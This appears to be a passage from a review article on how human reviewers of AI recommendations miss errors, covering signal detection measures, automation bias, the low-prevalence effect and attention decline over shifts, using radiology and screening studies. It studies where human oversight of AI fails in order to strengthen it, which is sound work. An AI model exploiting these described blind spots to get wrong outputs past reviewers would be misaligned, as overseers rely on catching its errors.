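# Training human reviewers to catch wrong AI recommendations: attention over long shifts, alert fatigue and practice on planted errors

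## The reviewer's task and how catching errors is measured

In human review of AI recommendations, an AI system proposes a decision and a person, the reviewer, checks it and can accept, change or reject it before it takes effect. Hospitals use this arrangement with software that reads scans, and banks use it with software that flags suspicious payments. The reviewer has access to the same evidence as the system and is meant to catch its mistakes. Some high-risk uses legally require a reviewer.

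Reviewers often let wrong AI recommendations through, and training is an obvious response. An organisation can warn its reviewers, let them practise on wrong outputs before they start, or plant known errors in their daily work to keep them alert. Much of the research on whether these methods help is older than today's AI. It comes from airport X-ray screening, mammography and industrial control rooms, where people also watch a long stream of mostly normal items for the occasional bad one. Judging that research requires a clear definition of the reviewer's task and a way to measure improvement.

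### One review, step by step

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework for human oversight, uses the example of software that looks for acute haemorrhage (fresh bleeding) in CT scans of the head. In a typical case, a patient comes into the emergency department after a fall and has a scan. The software highlights suspect regions and gives a probability that there is a bleed. When the radiologist opens the scan, the highlights and the probability are already on the screen.

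The radiologist then checks the software's reading by scrolling through the slices, examining the highlighted region closely and the rest with varying care, and comparing the images with the notes on why the patient came in. The radiologist then accepts the reading, overrides it, or amends it, for instance by agreeing that there is a bleed but placing it somewhere else. An amendment that corrects a wrong reading is counted as a rejection below.

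Gaube and colleagues classify this kind of work as error detection and say its success depends on how detectable the errors are, how well the reviewer can identify them, and how well the available interventions work. Training mostly affects the reviewer's ability. It won't help anyone find a bleed that is too faint to show on the scan.

### Errors, and the habits behind them

A commission error is following a wrong recommendation. For example, the software highlights a harmless calcium deposit and scores it as a probable bleed, and the radiologist reports a bleed. An omission error is missing a problem because the system did not point it out. For example, a thin bleed runs along the inside of the skull, but the software highlights nothing and the radiologist misses it.

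The two errors are harder to tell apart if the software prints "no haemorrhage" on every scan it considers clear, because the radiologist then has an explicit recommendation to follow. The difference can be ignored when counting errors if an unmarked scan is treated as a recommendation to report nothing, since both errors then consist of the reviewer accepting a wrong recommendation.

Researchers usually explain such errors by automation bias or complacency, which are easily confused. Automation bias is the tendency to give an automated recommendation more weight than the available evidence warrants. Complacency is checking an automated system less often or less fully than its known error rate calls for. A radiologist with automation bias may look at every slice, see the thin bright line, and decide that it must be an artefact because the software put the chance of a bleed at 2%. A complacent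 radiologist doesn't scroll to that slice, and so never sees the line.

Both cases appear in the hospital's records as a missed bleed. Telling them apart requires data on how the radiologist checked the scan, such as which slices they opened and for how long. Whether a quick check is complacent also depends on how often the software errs. Skimming its output may be perfectly sensible if the software errs once in a million cases, but is complacent if it errs once in fifty.

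### Four outcomes and two rates

A recommendation is either correct or wrong, and the reviewer either accepts or rejects it, so every review has one of four outcomes. Psychologists have long analysed such tasks with signal detection theory, which separates how well people can tell two kinds of thing apart from how readily they say "yes". In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) proposed applying the theory to people who oversee AI outputs.

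Take a reviewer who handles 1,000 recommendations, of which 20 are wrong.

| | Recommendation is wrong (20) | Recommendation is correct (980) |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer rejects it | 16 hits | 49 false alarms |
| Reviewer accepts it | 4 misses | 931 correct acceptances |

The hit rate is the share of wrong recommendations that the reviewer catches, here 16 out of 20, or 80%. The false alarm rate is the share of correct recommendations that the reviewer wrongly rejects, here 49 out of 980, or 5%. A false alarm is therefore the reviewer's mistake. If the software warns of a bleed that is not there, the warning is a false alert, and rejecting it counts as a hit.

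With a 5% false alarm rate, this reviewer rejects 65 of 1,000 recommendations and is right about only 16 of them. Three quarters of the rejections are mistakes because correct recommendations outnumber wrong ones by 49 to 1. Overall accuracy is an even poorer guide to how well the reviewer catches errors. The reviewer decides correctly in 947 of the 1,000 cases, while someone who accepted every recommendation unread would be correct in 980 and catch no errors.

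In live work, the organisation can check which of the 65 rejections were correct, but the 4 misses go unnoticed among the 935 accepted recommendations. It therefore cannot compute a hit rate without an independent way to tell which recommendations were wrong, such as a later audit, the patient's outcome or deliberately planted errors.

A hit can also be accidental, because a generally suspicious reviewer will reject some wrong recommendations for bad reasons. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) therefore recorded whether each rejection named the requirement that the recommendation violated. In their experiment, 98.1% of hits did. Their reviewers were language models checking another assistant's work, so only the idea for scoring applies to human reviewers, not the figure.

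### Sensitivity and criterion

Two numbers built from the hit rate and the false alarm rate do most of the work in this field:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

*Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives both formulas, with z as the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. The function z turns a percentage into the point that has that percentage of the area under a bell curve to its left, measured in standard deviations from the middle. So z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1.

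Each recommendation gives the reviewer some impression of how wrong it looks. Correct recommendations mostly look fine and wrong ones mostly look suspicious, but the bell curves for the two groups overlap, so the reviewer has to set a threshold and reject whatever falls beyond it. Sensitivity, d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the peaks of the two curves. It measures how well the reviewer tells wrong recommendations from correct ones, regardless of how readily they reject. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the peaks. A reviewer with a higher c requires more evidence before rejecting, and so rejects less.

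For the reviewer above, z(80%) is 0.842 and z(5%) is −1.645, so d′ is 0.842 + 1.645, or about 2.49, and c is about 0.40. The reviewer is good at telling wrong recommendations from correct ones and leans towards accepting. Someone who rejected 5% of recommendations at random would catch 5% of the wrong ones and have a d′ of zero.

The formulas assume that both curves are normal and equally wide, which may not hold for real judgements. They also fail at the extremes because z(100%) is infinite, so the score of a reviewer who catches all 20 errors needs a small correction. *Dubious decision evidence and criterion flexibility in recognition memory*, an experiment on human memory that did not involve AI, replaced a rate of 1 with 1 − 0.5/N, where N is the number of items of that kind. With 20 wrong recommendations, a perfect score is entered as 97.5%. Twenty errors are also too few for a precise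 estimate, since an observed hit rate of 16 out of 20 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 58% to 92%.

### Why catching more errors does not prove that training worked

If a reviewer catches 16 of 20 errors before a training course and 18 of 20 after it, the hit rate rises from 80% to 90%. To tell whether the course taught anything, the organisation also needs the false-alarm rate, the share of correct recommendations that the reviewer wrongly flags, which it may not have looked at.

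| | Errors caught (of 20) | Correct ones rejected (of 980) | Share of rejections that are justified | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the course | 16 | 49 | 25% | 2.49 | 0.40 |
| After, if the reviewer only rejects more readily | 18 | 112 | 14% | 2.49 | −0.04 |
| After, if the reviewer tells them apart better | 18 | 49 | 27% | 2.93 | 0.18 |

A reviewer who has merely become more suspicious catches the two extra errors and pays for them with 63 more false alarms. Nothing has changed in the ability to see what is wrong with a recommendation. A reviewer who has learned something catches the same two errors at no extra cost. (c falls in that case as well, even though the false alarm rate has not moved, because the midpoint from which c is measured shifts when the curves move apart. It is safer to read c next to the two rates than alone.)

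The test to put to any training result is therefore this: did discrimination improve, or only the readiness to reject?

A change in readiness to reject can be worthwhile on its own, in the example if a missed error does more than about 31 times as much harm as a wrong rejection. That may well be true of a missed brain bleed. But an organisation hardly needs a training course to produce this change, because instructions or feedback can do it. *Boosts in brain signal variability track liberal shifts in decision bias* used a laboratory detection task without AI, with instructions backed by penalties for missed targets in some blocks and for false alarms in others. Average c was −0.13 when the instructions stressed finding targets and 0.73 when they stressed avoiding false alarms, while d′ stayed similar. In a visual search experiment, *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence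 effect* found that one kind of false feedback raised false alarms with no significant change in d′. People who seldom see a wrong item tend to shift the other way, requiring more evidence before they reject one.

Chen and colleagues report an unusually clear example of a shift in criterion, again with language models as the reviewers. Half of the recommendations contained a planted error, and the researchers varied how much detail each recommendation came with about how it had been checked. With no account of the checking, the models caught 99% of the errors and wrongly rejected 39% of the correct recommendations. With a detailed account, they caught nearly all the errors and rejected 60% of the correct recommendations. d′ changed little, from 2.42 to 2.66, while c went from −0.94 to −1.59 and accuracy fell from 80% to 70%. A reader who saw only the accuracy figures would wrongly conclude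 that the models had become worse at spotting errors.

The most useful numbers on people who receive real AI advice come from *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026), which pooled 10 datasets with over 41,000 judgements by 1,229 people, on subjects from skin cancer to deepfake videos. The person's own judgement and the AI's disagreed in about a third of cases. When the AI was wrong in these cases, people kept their own answer 80% of the time, the same hit rate as the reviewer in the worked example. When the AI was right, they adopted its answer only 34% of the time, a false alarm rate of 66%. These two averages give a d′ of about 0.43 and a c of about −0.63. The calculation is rough because it combines very different tasks and leaves out every case in which the person and the AI agreed from the start. Still, it shows why a hit rate can mislead when quoted by itself, since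 people rejected most of the advice that contradicted them, whether it was right or wrong.

(Berger and colleagues count following correct advice as the hit, so a positive c in their paper means a reluctance to take advice. Swapping the convention flips the sign of c and leaves d′ alone.)

Training studies have the same problem. Harries, Yang and colleagues (2014), in *Identifying and enhancing risk thresholds in the detection of elder financial abuse*, randomly assigned 154 novice professionals to online training or no training, and had them judge written scenarios in which an older person might be a victim. No AI was involved, and the right answers were the opinions of 33 experienced professionals. After training, the trained group was more certain of abuse than the controls, at 64.6 against 61.4 on a 100-point scale. In the signal detection analysis, this difference was attributed to a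 greater tendency to answer "at risk", with c moving from −0.12 before training to −0.34 after it. The researchers still concluded that training had improved judgement, partly because the trained group did better on curves that plot hits against false alarms over a range of criteria. They may be right, but only 5 of the 15 scenarios after training were cases of abuse, which is little evidence for judging whether people had become better at recognising abuse or just more inclined to suspect it.

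Counting only hits can also hide a success. In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination*, Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026) gave 32 US government analysts a 30-minute lesson in telling AI-generated images from real photographs. The analysts judged the images unaided, so the results apply to reviewing AI recommendations only by analogy. Accuracy rose by 9 percentage points from 72%. Most of the gain came from real photographs, where accuracy rose by 14.2 points (with a wide margin, from 0.7 to 27.7), which means the false alarm rate fell. Kamali and colleagues report that earlier training of this sort had tended to raise false alarms. In one experiment, people became nearly 20 points better at spotting fake faces but 5 points worse at recognising real ones. A manager who counted only the fakes caught would have ranked that earlier course far above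 the analysts' lesson.

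## Why reviewers pass wrong recommendations, above all rare ones

Reviewers pass wrong recommendations mainly because they give the system's judgement too much weight and stop expecting it to be wrong. Deference can cause a mistake on the first case of the day, because the recommendation is on the screen before the reviewer has formed a view. The rarity of errors takes longer to have an effect. After hundreds of correct recommendations, the reviewer looks less hard and wants more proof before objecting. Researchers have studied deference mainly with real or simulated AI recommendations, but most evidence on rarity comes from people searching pictures for hidden objects, usually without AI.

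### Deference to the recommendation

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives an early estimate of deference to AI. In the study, 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. They saw a suggested grade for each mammogram, presented as the output of an AI system that was in fact simulated. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

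| Radiologists | Correct grades when the suggestion was right | Correct grades when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists gave mammograms the correct grade less than half the time when the AI's suggestion was wrong. They had worked for more than 15 years on average, according to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*, a news article from the Radiological Society of North America.

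The radiologists did reject some suggestions. The inexperienced group gave the wrong grade after about 20% of correct suggestions, which means they rejected those suggestions. When the suggestion was wrong, they rejected it and gave the right grade about 20% of the time. If those were all their rejections, their d′ was roughly zero, meaning they were no more likely to reject a wrong suggestion than a correct one. The same calculation gives the very experienced group a d′ of about 0.8. Both values are minimums, because a radiologist can reject a wrong suggestion and still pick another wrong grade.

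It is less clear how much of this the AI caused, because the figures compare mammograms with correct suggestions to mammograms with wrong ones and don't show how the same people would have graded those 12 mammograms without the AI. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, adds that systems in clinical use make far fewer than 12 errors in 40, and that no patient's care depended on the answers. He takes the experiment as evidence that wrong advice can mislead radiologists, but doesn't treat its percentages as estimates for routine screening.

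Studies often lack a baseline for how reviewers answer without AI. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with residents reading breast images, counted a response as automation bias if it matched the AI's incorrect suggestion. Some residents might have given the same wrong answer without the AI.

Two small studies compare the same readers with and without AI. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery) in 20 brain scans, once with the AI's marks and once without. Some marks were false alerts on harmless features. On those scans, inexperienced readers called the image unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI and in only 7 of 30 with it. The number fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed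 at 19 for very experienced readers. Following a false mark is a commission error, and extensive experience seems to have protected readers against it completely, although 30 readings per group is a small sample.

In the other study, which concerns omission errors, Sánchez describes an experiment in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service read 60 examinations with and without AI prompts while a device tracked their eyes. Of the cancers that the AI missed, the median reader found 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a trade-press report with the same figures, adds that readers looked at these cancers less often and for less time when they had the prompts. So at least part of the drop came from how they searched rather than how they judged what they saw. This is consistent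 with complacency, but the experimenters deliberately filled the test set with AI errors, so readers met them more often than they would in a clinic.

People also tend to follow wrong advice from other people. Sánchez cites another experiment in which physicians received the same incorrect advice, attributed either to an AI system or to a human expert. Their accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases. "Automation bias" may therefore be partly a name for how people take advice in general when they are unsure.

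### Experts who resist wrong advice

People also sometimes resist good recommendations. Sánchez reports a randomised trial in which 50 physicians worked through difficult written cases. Those with access to the language model GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, while the model alone scored 92%. The physicians with access evidently did not use many of its better answers, and the trial did not establish why. Berger and colleagues' pooled data showed the same reluctance on a larger scale.

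In *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026), 12 people with teaching experience scored 12 instructional videos from 1 to 5 on ten aspects, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They first scored every video alone. They then saw the scores and reasons given by an AI judge built on a large language model, rated how far they agreed with each one, and could revise their own scores. The researchers warned them that the AI could be wrong, but did not say that they had planted errors by changing some of its scores by at least two points. A check confirmed that 26 of these errors could be verified from the video itself.

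The experts caught 44% of the planted errors, which meant giving them an agreement rating of 1 or 2 out of 5. They also objected to 10% of the correct AI scores. These rates give a d′ of about 1.1 and a c of about 0.7, so the experts could partly tell good scores from bad ones but clearly leaned towards acceptance. They caught larger errors much more often, catching 29% of those two points off, 41% of those three points off and 55% of those four points off. They noticed undeserved praise (51%) more often than undeserved criticism (40%).

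The experts then revised their own score in only 21% of the ratings where the AI score was a planted error, and in 17% of those where it was correct. Dong and colleagues conclude that experts often recognise a bad output without necessarily changing their own rating. The experts had already committed to a score, so if it was sound, keeping it was the right response to a wrong AI score. Of the 312 ratings involving planted errors, only about 11 moved towards the planted score. A wrong AI score did harm here only if the expert adopted it. But in a workflow where the recommendation takes effect unless somebody rejects it, a reviewer who notices an error and does nothing lets it through.

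The study's answer key is a weak spot because a single researcher settled the reference scores after seeing the AI's comments. But the experts' ability to tell planted errors from correct scores was almost the same under four other ways of setting the key. The planted errors were also common, with 26 in the analysis alongside 80 correct scores.

Some failures to catch errors have little to do with deference. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 online workers checked greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves. The workers corrected 82% of garbled figures and about 77% of figures from the wrong year or the wrong category of emissions, but only 31% of errors that required an understanding of the rules for what counts as a valid figure.

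For one table, by contrast, the suggestion was correct, but recognizing this took specialist knowledge of emissions accounting. Only 21% of the workers judged it properly, and the rest rejected it. Someone who defers too much would have accepted it. The workers lacked knowledge of the subject, which leads reviewers to reject good recommendations as well as accept bad ones.

Beck and colleagues also found that workers with a less favourable view of AI let fewer errors through and wrongly rejected more correct suggestions, though their overall accuracy was higher. People rejected fewer suggestions, whether right or wrong, when they had to spend a few extra seconds typing in the correct value for each one they rejected.

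### Does deference fade on realistic tasks?

Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, argue roughly that most of the evidence for automation bias is a poor guide to how professionals behave, because it comes from bored participants with nothing at stake. They counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Those four all tested subject experts on tasks that fitted their work, including clinicians considering AI treatment recommendations. Many of the nine used paid online workers on tasks in which they had no stake, such as guessing whether a criminal would reoffend. The few of the nine that combined real experts with realistic tasks found much weaker evidence of bias.

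The count is rough because it cites one study twice and the studies differ in more than their participants. The mammography results also cast doubt on the idea that expertise and a familiar task are enough. Dratsch and colleagues' radiologists were doing a familiar task, grading mammograms, and the ten screening readers were doing their usual job, yet both groups did far worse when the AI was wrong. It may matter that neither test had consequences for a patient, but the aneurysm readings had none either, and the very experienced readers held firm in those.

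Reviewers do seem to defer to wrong AI recommendations, but how much they defer varies too widely for any single percentage to carry over to a new workplace. Experienced reviewers deferred less in both radiology experiments that report results by experience. Obvious errors are also easier to catch than subtle ones.

### Rare targets and the two thresholds

The dual threshold model, a leading account of how people search for rare things, treats when to stop looking and what to report as separate decisions. Someone searching an X-ray of a suitcase for a knife has a quitting threshold, which is how long they search before answering that there is no knife, and an identification threshold, which is how much evidence they require before calling an item a knife.

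In the head-scan example, a radiologist whose software has been right for weeks may close the scan too soon, which looks like complacency. Or they may dismiss a faint line they would have called a bleed a month earlier, which looks like automation bias. When the thing they are looking for is rare, people can make both mistakes even without a recommendation to defer to.

People miss a larger share of targets when targets become rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) cite experiments in which changing only the prevalence raised the miss rate from 10% to 30–40% or more. Their meta-analysis, published in July 2026, is the largest synthesis of this work so far, with 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compares performance at low prevalence (1–30% of trials with a target) with performance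 at medium prevalence (40–60%).

People demanded much more evidence before reporting a target when targets were rare. Their criterion was on average 1.80 standard deviations lower at medium prevalence than at low prevalence (Hedges' g = −1.80, 95% confidence interval −2.14 to −1.46). Their sensitivity showed no reliable change (g = 0.13, interval −0.11 to 0.37).

The direction of the shift is more certain than its size. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, which can happen when small studies with weak results go unpublished. Caruso and colleagues think real differences between the experiments are a more likely explanation, and they may be right, but the average could still overstate the shift. They also had usable data for fewer than half of the roughly 140 comparisons that met their criteria. However, they estimate that a new study's result would probably fall between −3.50 and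 −0.10, so the shift could be anything from enormous to trivial but would probably be in the same direction.

The shift was larger by about 0.97 when people learned after every trial whether they had been right than when they received no feedback, though the interval was wide (0.08 to 1.86). This is probably because a searcher who seldom meets a target is mostly told "correct, nothing there", which confirms each time that targets are rare. Feedback summarized at the end of a block of trials had no detectable effect on the shift, but all six estimates came from one publication.

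In live work, a reviewer may wait months to learn that they missed something, if they ever do. Caruso and colleagues warn that laboratory studies with constant feedback may exaggerate the effect for such jobs. They describe experiments on road hazards and on blood cells in which the effect appeared only when people got feedback. In some simpler sorting tasks without feedback, people did the opposite, widening the category to include more items as real examples became rare. A reviewer who never hears about outcomes might therefore show a smaller effect than the average. But reviewers can still learn in other ways that errors are rare, such as by being told the system's accuracy.

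Experience seems to help people resist a wrong suggestion, but there is no comparable sign that it stops professionals from becoming reluctant to report targets when they are rare. Expertise did not reliably change the size of that shift. Caruso and colleagues cite earlier work in which radiologists and airport screeners showed much the same pattern as novices.

### Why missing rare errors can minimise mistakes

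Signal detection theory predicts that a reviewer who is trying to make as few mistakes as possible will shift their criterion when wrong recommendations are rare, and require stronger evidence before rejecting one. The low-prevalence effect therefore need not be a sign of laziness.

Put the midpoint between the two bell curves at zero, so that correct recommendations peak at −d′/2 and wrong ones at +d′/2. Suppose that a recommendation looks suspicious to degree x. Under the usual assumption of equally wide normal curves, a wrong recommendation is e^(d′x) times as likely as a correct one to look that suspicious. The reviewer must also allow for how common wrong recommendations are. If p is the share that are wrong, the odds against any one being wrong are (1 − p)/p before the reviewer looks at it. Rejecting is the better bet only when the evidence outweighs those odds:

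e^(d′x) > (1 − p)/p

Taking logarithms and dividing by d′ gives the threshold that minimises total errors:

c = ln[(1 − p)/p] / d′

The hit rate is then the area under a standard bell curve to the left of d′/2 − c.

If half of the recommendations are wrong, the odds are even, so c is zero and a reviewer with a d′ of 2.5 has a hit rate of about 89%. If 2% are wrong, the odds against an error are 49 to 1. The natural logarithm of 49 is 3.89, and dividing it by 2.5 gives a c of 1.56. The hit rate then falls to about 38%, even though the reviewer's eyesight, knowledge and effort haven't changed.

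| Share of recommendations that are wrong | Wrong ones in 1,000 | Best c | Hit rate | Wrong ones accepted | Correct ones rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 0.00 | 89% | 53 | 53 |
| 10% | 100 | 0.88 | 64% | 36 | 15 |
| 2% | 20 | 1.56 | 38% | 12 | 2 |
| 1% | 10 | 1.84 | 28% | 7 | 1 |

The reviewer in the earlier example caught 16 of 20 errors and made 53 mistakes in all. The reviewer who minimises total mistakes makes only about 15, but catches only about 8 of the 20 errors. An organisation that ranks its staff by overall accuracy would prefer the second reviewer, who lets more bleeds through.

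The formula gives this advice because it counts every mistake as equally bad. If a miss costs k times as much as a false alarm, the best criterion becomes:

c = ln[(1 − p)/(k × p)] / d′

With 2% of recommendations wrong and k at 49, the weight given to a miss exactly offsets the odds against an error, so the best criterion returns to zero. The hit rate goes back to 89%, but false alarms rise from 2 to about 104 per 1,000 recommendations. Whether that is acceptable depends on the consequences of a false alarm, such as a second reading by a colleague or a delay for the patient. The organisation has to make this judgement, otherwise each reviewer will make it privately.

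People do not follow the formula exactly. It predicts that misses should rise from 11% to 62% at 2% prevalence, but in the experiments that Caruso and colleagues cite, they rose from 10% to 30–40%. The formula also assumes that the reviewer knows both p and d′, which nobody does in practice. Still, it shows that a reviewer can miss most rare errors while behaving sensibly for the goal they think they have. The laboratory experiment on decision bias showed that penalties for missed targets can move the criterion back. Another proposed remedy is to plant known errors in live work, which makes wrong items less rare.

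### A more accurate AI leaves errors that are easier to miss

Suppose a new version of an AI system cuts its error rate from 10% to 2%. In the table above, the reviewer then catches only 38% of the wrong recommendations, down from 64%. Wrong recommendations fall to a fifth, but those that get past the reviewer fall only to about a third, from 36 to 12 per 1,000. The new version is still safer overall, but anyone who assumes the reviewer will catch the same share of errors as before will overestimate how safe it is.

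The remaining errors may also be harder to see, because improving a system could well remove the crude mistakes first and leave the kind that Beck and colleagues' workers usually missed. This has to be checked for each system. If d′ drops to 1.5 while 2% of recommendations are wrong, a reviewer who makes as few mistakes as possible overall catches only about 3% of the wrong ones. At the d′ of 1.1 measured in EduPanel, that reviewer would accept practically everything.

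Rarity also makes the software's misses harder to catch than its false alerts. Suppose 100 of 1,000 head scans show a bleed, and the software marks 90 of those along with 45 of the 900 clear scans. A third of the 135 marked scans are false alerts, so the radiologist gets regular practice at rejecting them. The 865 unmarked scans contain only 10 bleeds, or about one in 87, compared with one in ten across all the scans. By the same formula, a radiologist with a d′ of 2.5 would catch 64% of bleeds when reading all the scans unaided, but only about 30% of those the software missed.

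The fall from 71% to 39% in the eye-tracking study is consistent with the calculation but doesn't confirm it, because the test set contained many AI errors and the whole drop could be due to reviewers trusting the AI when it gave no prompt.

### How far this has been tested with AI recommendations

Errors were common in the experiments with AI recommendations described above. Dratsch and colleagues made 30% of the suggestions wrong in their main set. In EduPanel, planted errors made up about a quarter of the scores analysed, and in Beck and colleagues' study, four of the seven suggestions that counted were wrong. If the results from visual search carry over, reviewers who miss many errors at these rates would miss an even larger share when only 1 or 2% of recommendations are wrong. The published hit rates may therefore overstate how many errors reviewers would catch from a good system in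 daily use.

Two studies come closer to testing the effect of rare AI errors. Beck and colleagues varied workers' first impression of the AI by making its first three suggestions either all correct or all wrong, which had no meaningful influence on how the workers handled the next seven. Three cases are a very short history compared with months of reliable output, so the result is little evidence about rarity. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, studied prevalence alongside a commercial AI system. Radiologists read a set of mammograms in which half the women had cancer, first without the AI and then, after a six-week gap, with it. But the prevalence of cancer is different from the AI's error rate, which could be 1% even in a set where half the patients are ill.

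There are reasons to expect a similar effect with AI recommendations. The mathematics is the same whether the rare item is a knife or a wrong recommendation, and checking an unmarked scan for a missed bleed is a search for a rare target. The size of the effect could differ, because a reviewer who sees a recommendation is not searching from scratch, and Caruso and colleagues list computer-aided detection and AI cues among the factors that shape the low-prevalence effect. Even within visual search, most of the evidence comes from prevalences between 2 and 5%. Few studies test prevalences below 1%, which is how rarely a very accurate system would be wrong.

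A direct test would take a lot of reviewers' time, because at an error rate of 1%, each reviewer has to check 2,000 recommendations to see just 20 wrong ones.

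## Whether attention declines over a session and a shift

A reviewer who sees one wrong recommendation in a hundred has to stay alert through many correct ones. In laboratory tests of this kind of watching, people usually miss more as time goes on, often within half an hour. Psychologists call this the vigilance decrement. But in field studies of breast screening and airport security, professionals working at a comfortable pace have mostly kept up their detection for an hour or so. The main change over a session is in how readily they flag a problem.

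Changes in attention over minutes in a session, hours in a shift and weeks of working with a reliable system should be considered separately, because a tired reviewer needs a different remedy from one who has stopped expecting errors. The laboratory work and the best field data concern changes over minutes. They come from people monitoring dials, reading mammograms and screening suitcases without AI recommendations, so applying the findings to AI review is an extrapolation.

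### Mackworth's clock test

During the Second World War, Britain's Royal Air Force found that radar operators spotted fewer submarines after about 30 minutes on watch and fewer aircraft after about 45. The psychologist Norman Mackworth reproduced the problem in the laboratory. For two hours, RAF observers watched a clock-like hand move in steps and had to report whenever it jumped two positions instead of one. Their performance dropped after half an hour, and Mackworth recommended 30-minute shifts for any task that needs constant vigilance (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024, *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*).

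*The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025), a review of 75 years of vigilance research, reports that Mackworth could reduce or remove the decline in attention by giving people a half-hour break, telephoning them during the watch or telling them how well they were doing, but that urging them to be especially attentive had no effect.

The double jump in the test lasts only an instant, so an observer who glances away at the wrong moment misses it. In most reviewing, the material stays available. A radiologist whose mind wanders for five seconds can look at a head scan again, because it stays on the screen until they move on. *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time*, a paper on radiology experiments, lists other features that make the decline steeper: a fast stream of events, a heavy load on working memory, and signals that barely stand out from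 their background. Reviewing a quick succession of AI outputs for subtle errors could have all of these.

### Reluctance, lost ability and lapses

Suppose the reviewer from the earlier example, who catches 16 of 20 wrong recommendations when fresh, catches only 14 after an hour. They may have become more reluctant to reject recommendations (a higher criterion) or worse at seeing what is wrong with them (lower sensitivity). They may also be having lapses of attention, accepting one in eight recommendations without taking it in but judging the rest as well as before.

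| State of the reviewer | Errors caught (of 20) | Correct ones rejected (of 980) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh | 16 | 49 | 2.49 | 0.40 |
| More reluctant to reject | 14 | 24 | 2.49 | 0.72 |
| Less able to tell them apart | 14 | 49 | 2.17 | 0.56 |
| Not attending to one case in eight | 14 | 43 | 2.23 | 0.59 |

Growing reluctance halves false alarms, so it is fairly easy to recognise. Lapses are much harder to identify because they lower hits and false alarms in the same proportion, which in the formulas looks like a mixture of lower sensitivity and a higher criterion. Klein and Feltmate make the same point about experiments in general. In live work, nobody could tell the last two rows apart with only 20 errors.

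Researchers have argued over these possibilities since 1963, when Broadbent and Gregory attributed the effect of time on watch to a higher criterion, while J. Mackworth and Taylor found a drop in sensitivity (d′). One proposed explanation for the conflicting results was that slow tasks mostly raise the criterion and fast ones reduce sensitivity. But in 1965 Broadbent and Gregory showed people a flash every 3.5 seconds and again found no drop in d′.

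Klein and Feltmate point out that many reports of lost sensitivity are open to doubt because people in these experiments make so few false alarms. If the false alarm rate is already close to zero, it has no room to fall, so when people grow more reluctant to respond, only their hit rate drops. The calculated d′ then falls even if their sensitivity hasn't changed. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, another recent review, notes that researchers still rely heavily on hit rates and reaction times, and cites work that attributes much of the decline to a strategic change in people's readiness to respond.

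### Why performance might decline

One explanation for the decline is that continuous work uses up a limited supply of attention. Another is underload, in which the task is so monotonous that the mind drifts. A third, which Kurzban and colleagues proposed in 2013, is that the mind keeps weighing the task against whatever else it could be doing, so effort on a dull job seems less and less worthwhile.

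| Explanation | Where the decline should be steepest | What should restore performance |
|---|---|---|
| Depleted resources | Fast or difficult work | Rest |
| Underload and mind-wandering | Slow, monotonous work | Variety, or more to do |
| Rising cost of staying on task | Dull work with little at stake | Higher stakes, or a switch to something else |

The idea of a depleted supply has trouble explaining the effect of Mackworth's telephone call, since answering the phone is hardly a rest. That his urging failed is less of a problem for the cost account than it looks, because telling people to concentrate doesn't make the task more rewarding. In *The Sustained Attention Paradox*, a critical commentary on this literature, Sharpe and Tyndall object that depletion doesn't explain how quickly performance drops or how quickly a short break restores it, and that underload doesn't explain declines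 in complex, engaging tasks.

In one hybrid account, Thomson and colleagues (2015) suggest that the supply of attention stays the same but people lose the control needed to keep other thoughts out. In another, Rubinstein (2020), writing about X-ray inspection, proposes that people deliberately change how they respond to save effort. If so, hits, false alarms and time per image should all fall, whereas in the classical laboratory pattern hits fall while false alarms and response times rise.

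### Two hundred mammograms without a break

In English breast screening, two readers examine each woman's mammograms, usually in batches of a few dozen. If both read a batch in the same order and their attention declines towards the end, they will be least attentive on the same women. *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings* (Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues, 2016) reported the CO-OPS trial, which tested reversing the order for one reader to prevent this. Software randomly assigned each batch to be read in the same order by both readers or in opposite orders. The trial covered 1,194,147 women, 46 screening centres and 360 readers.

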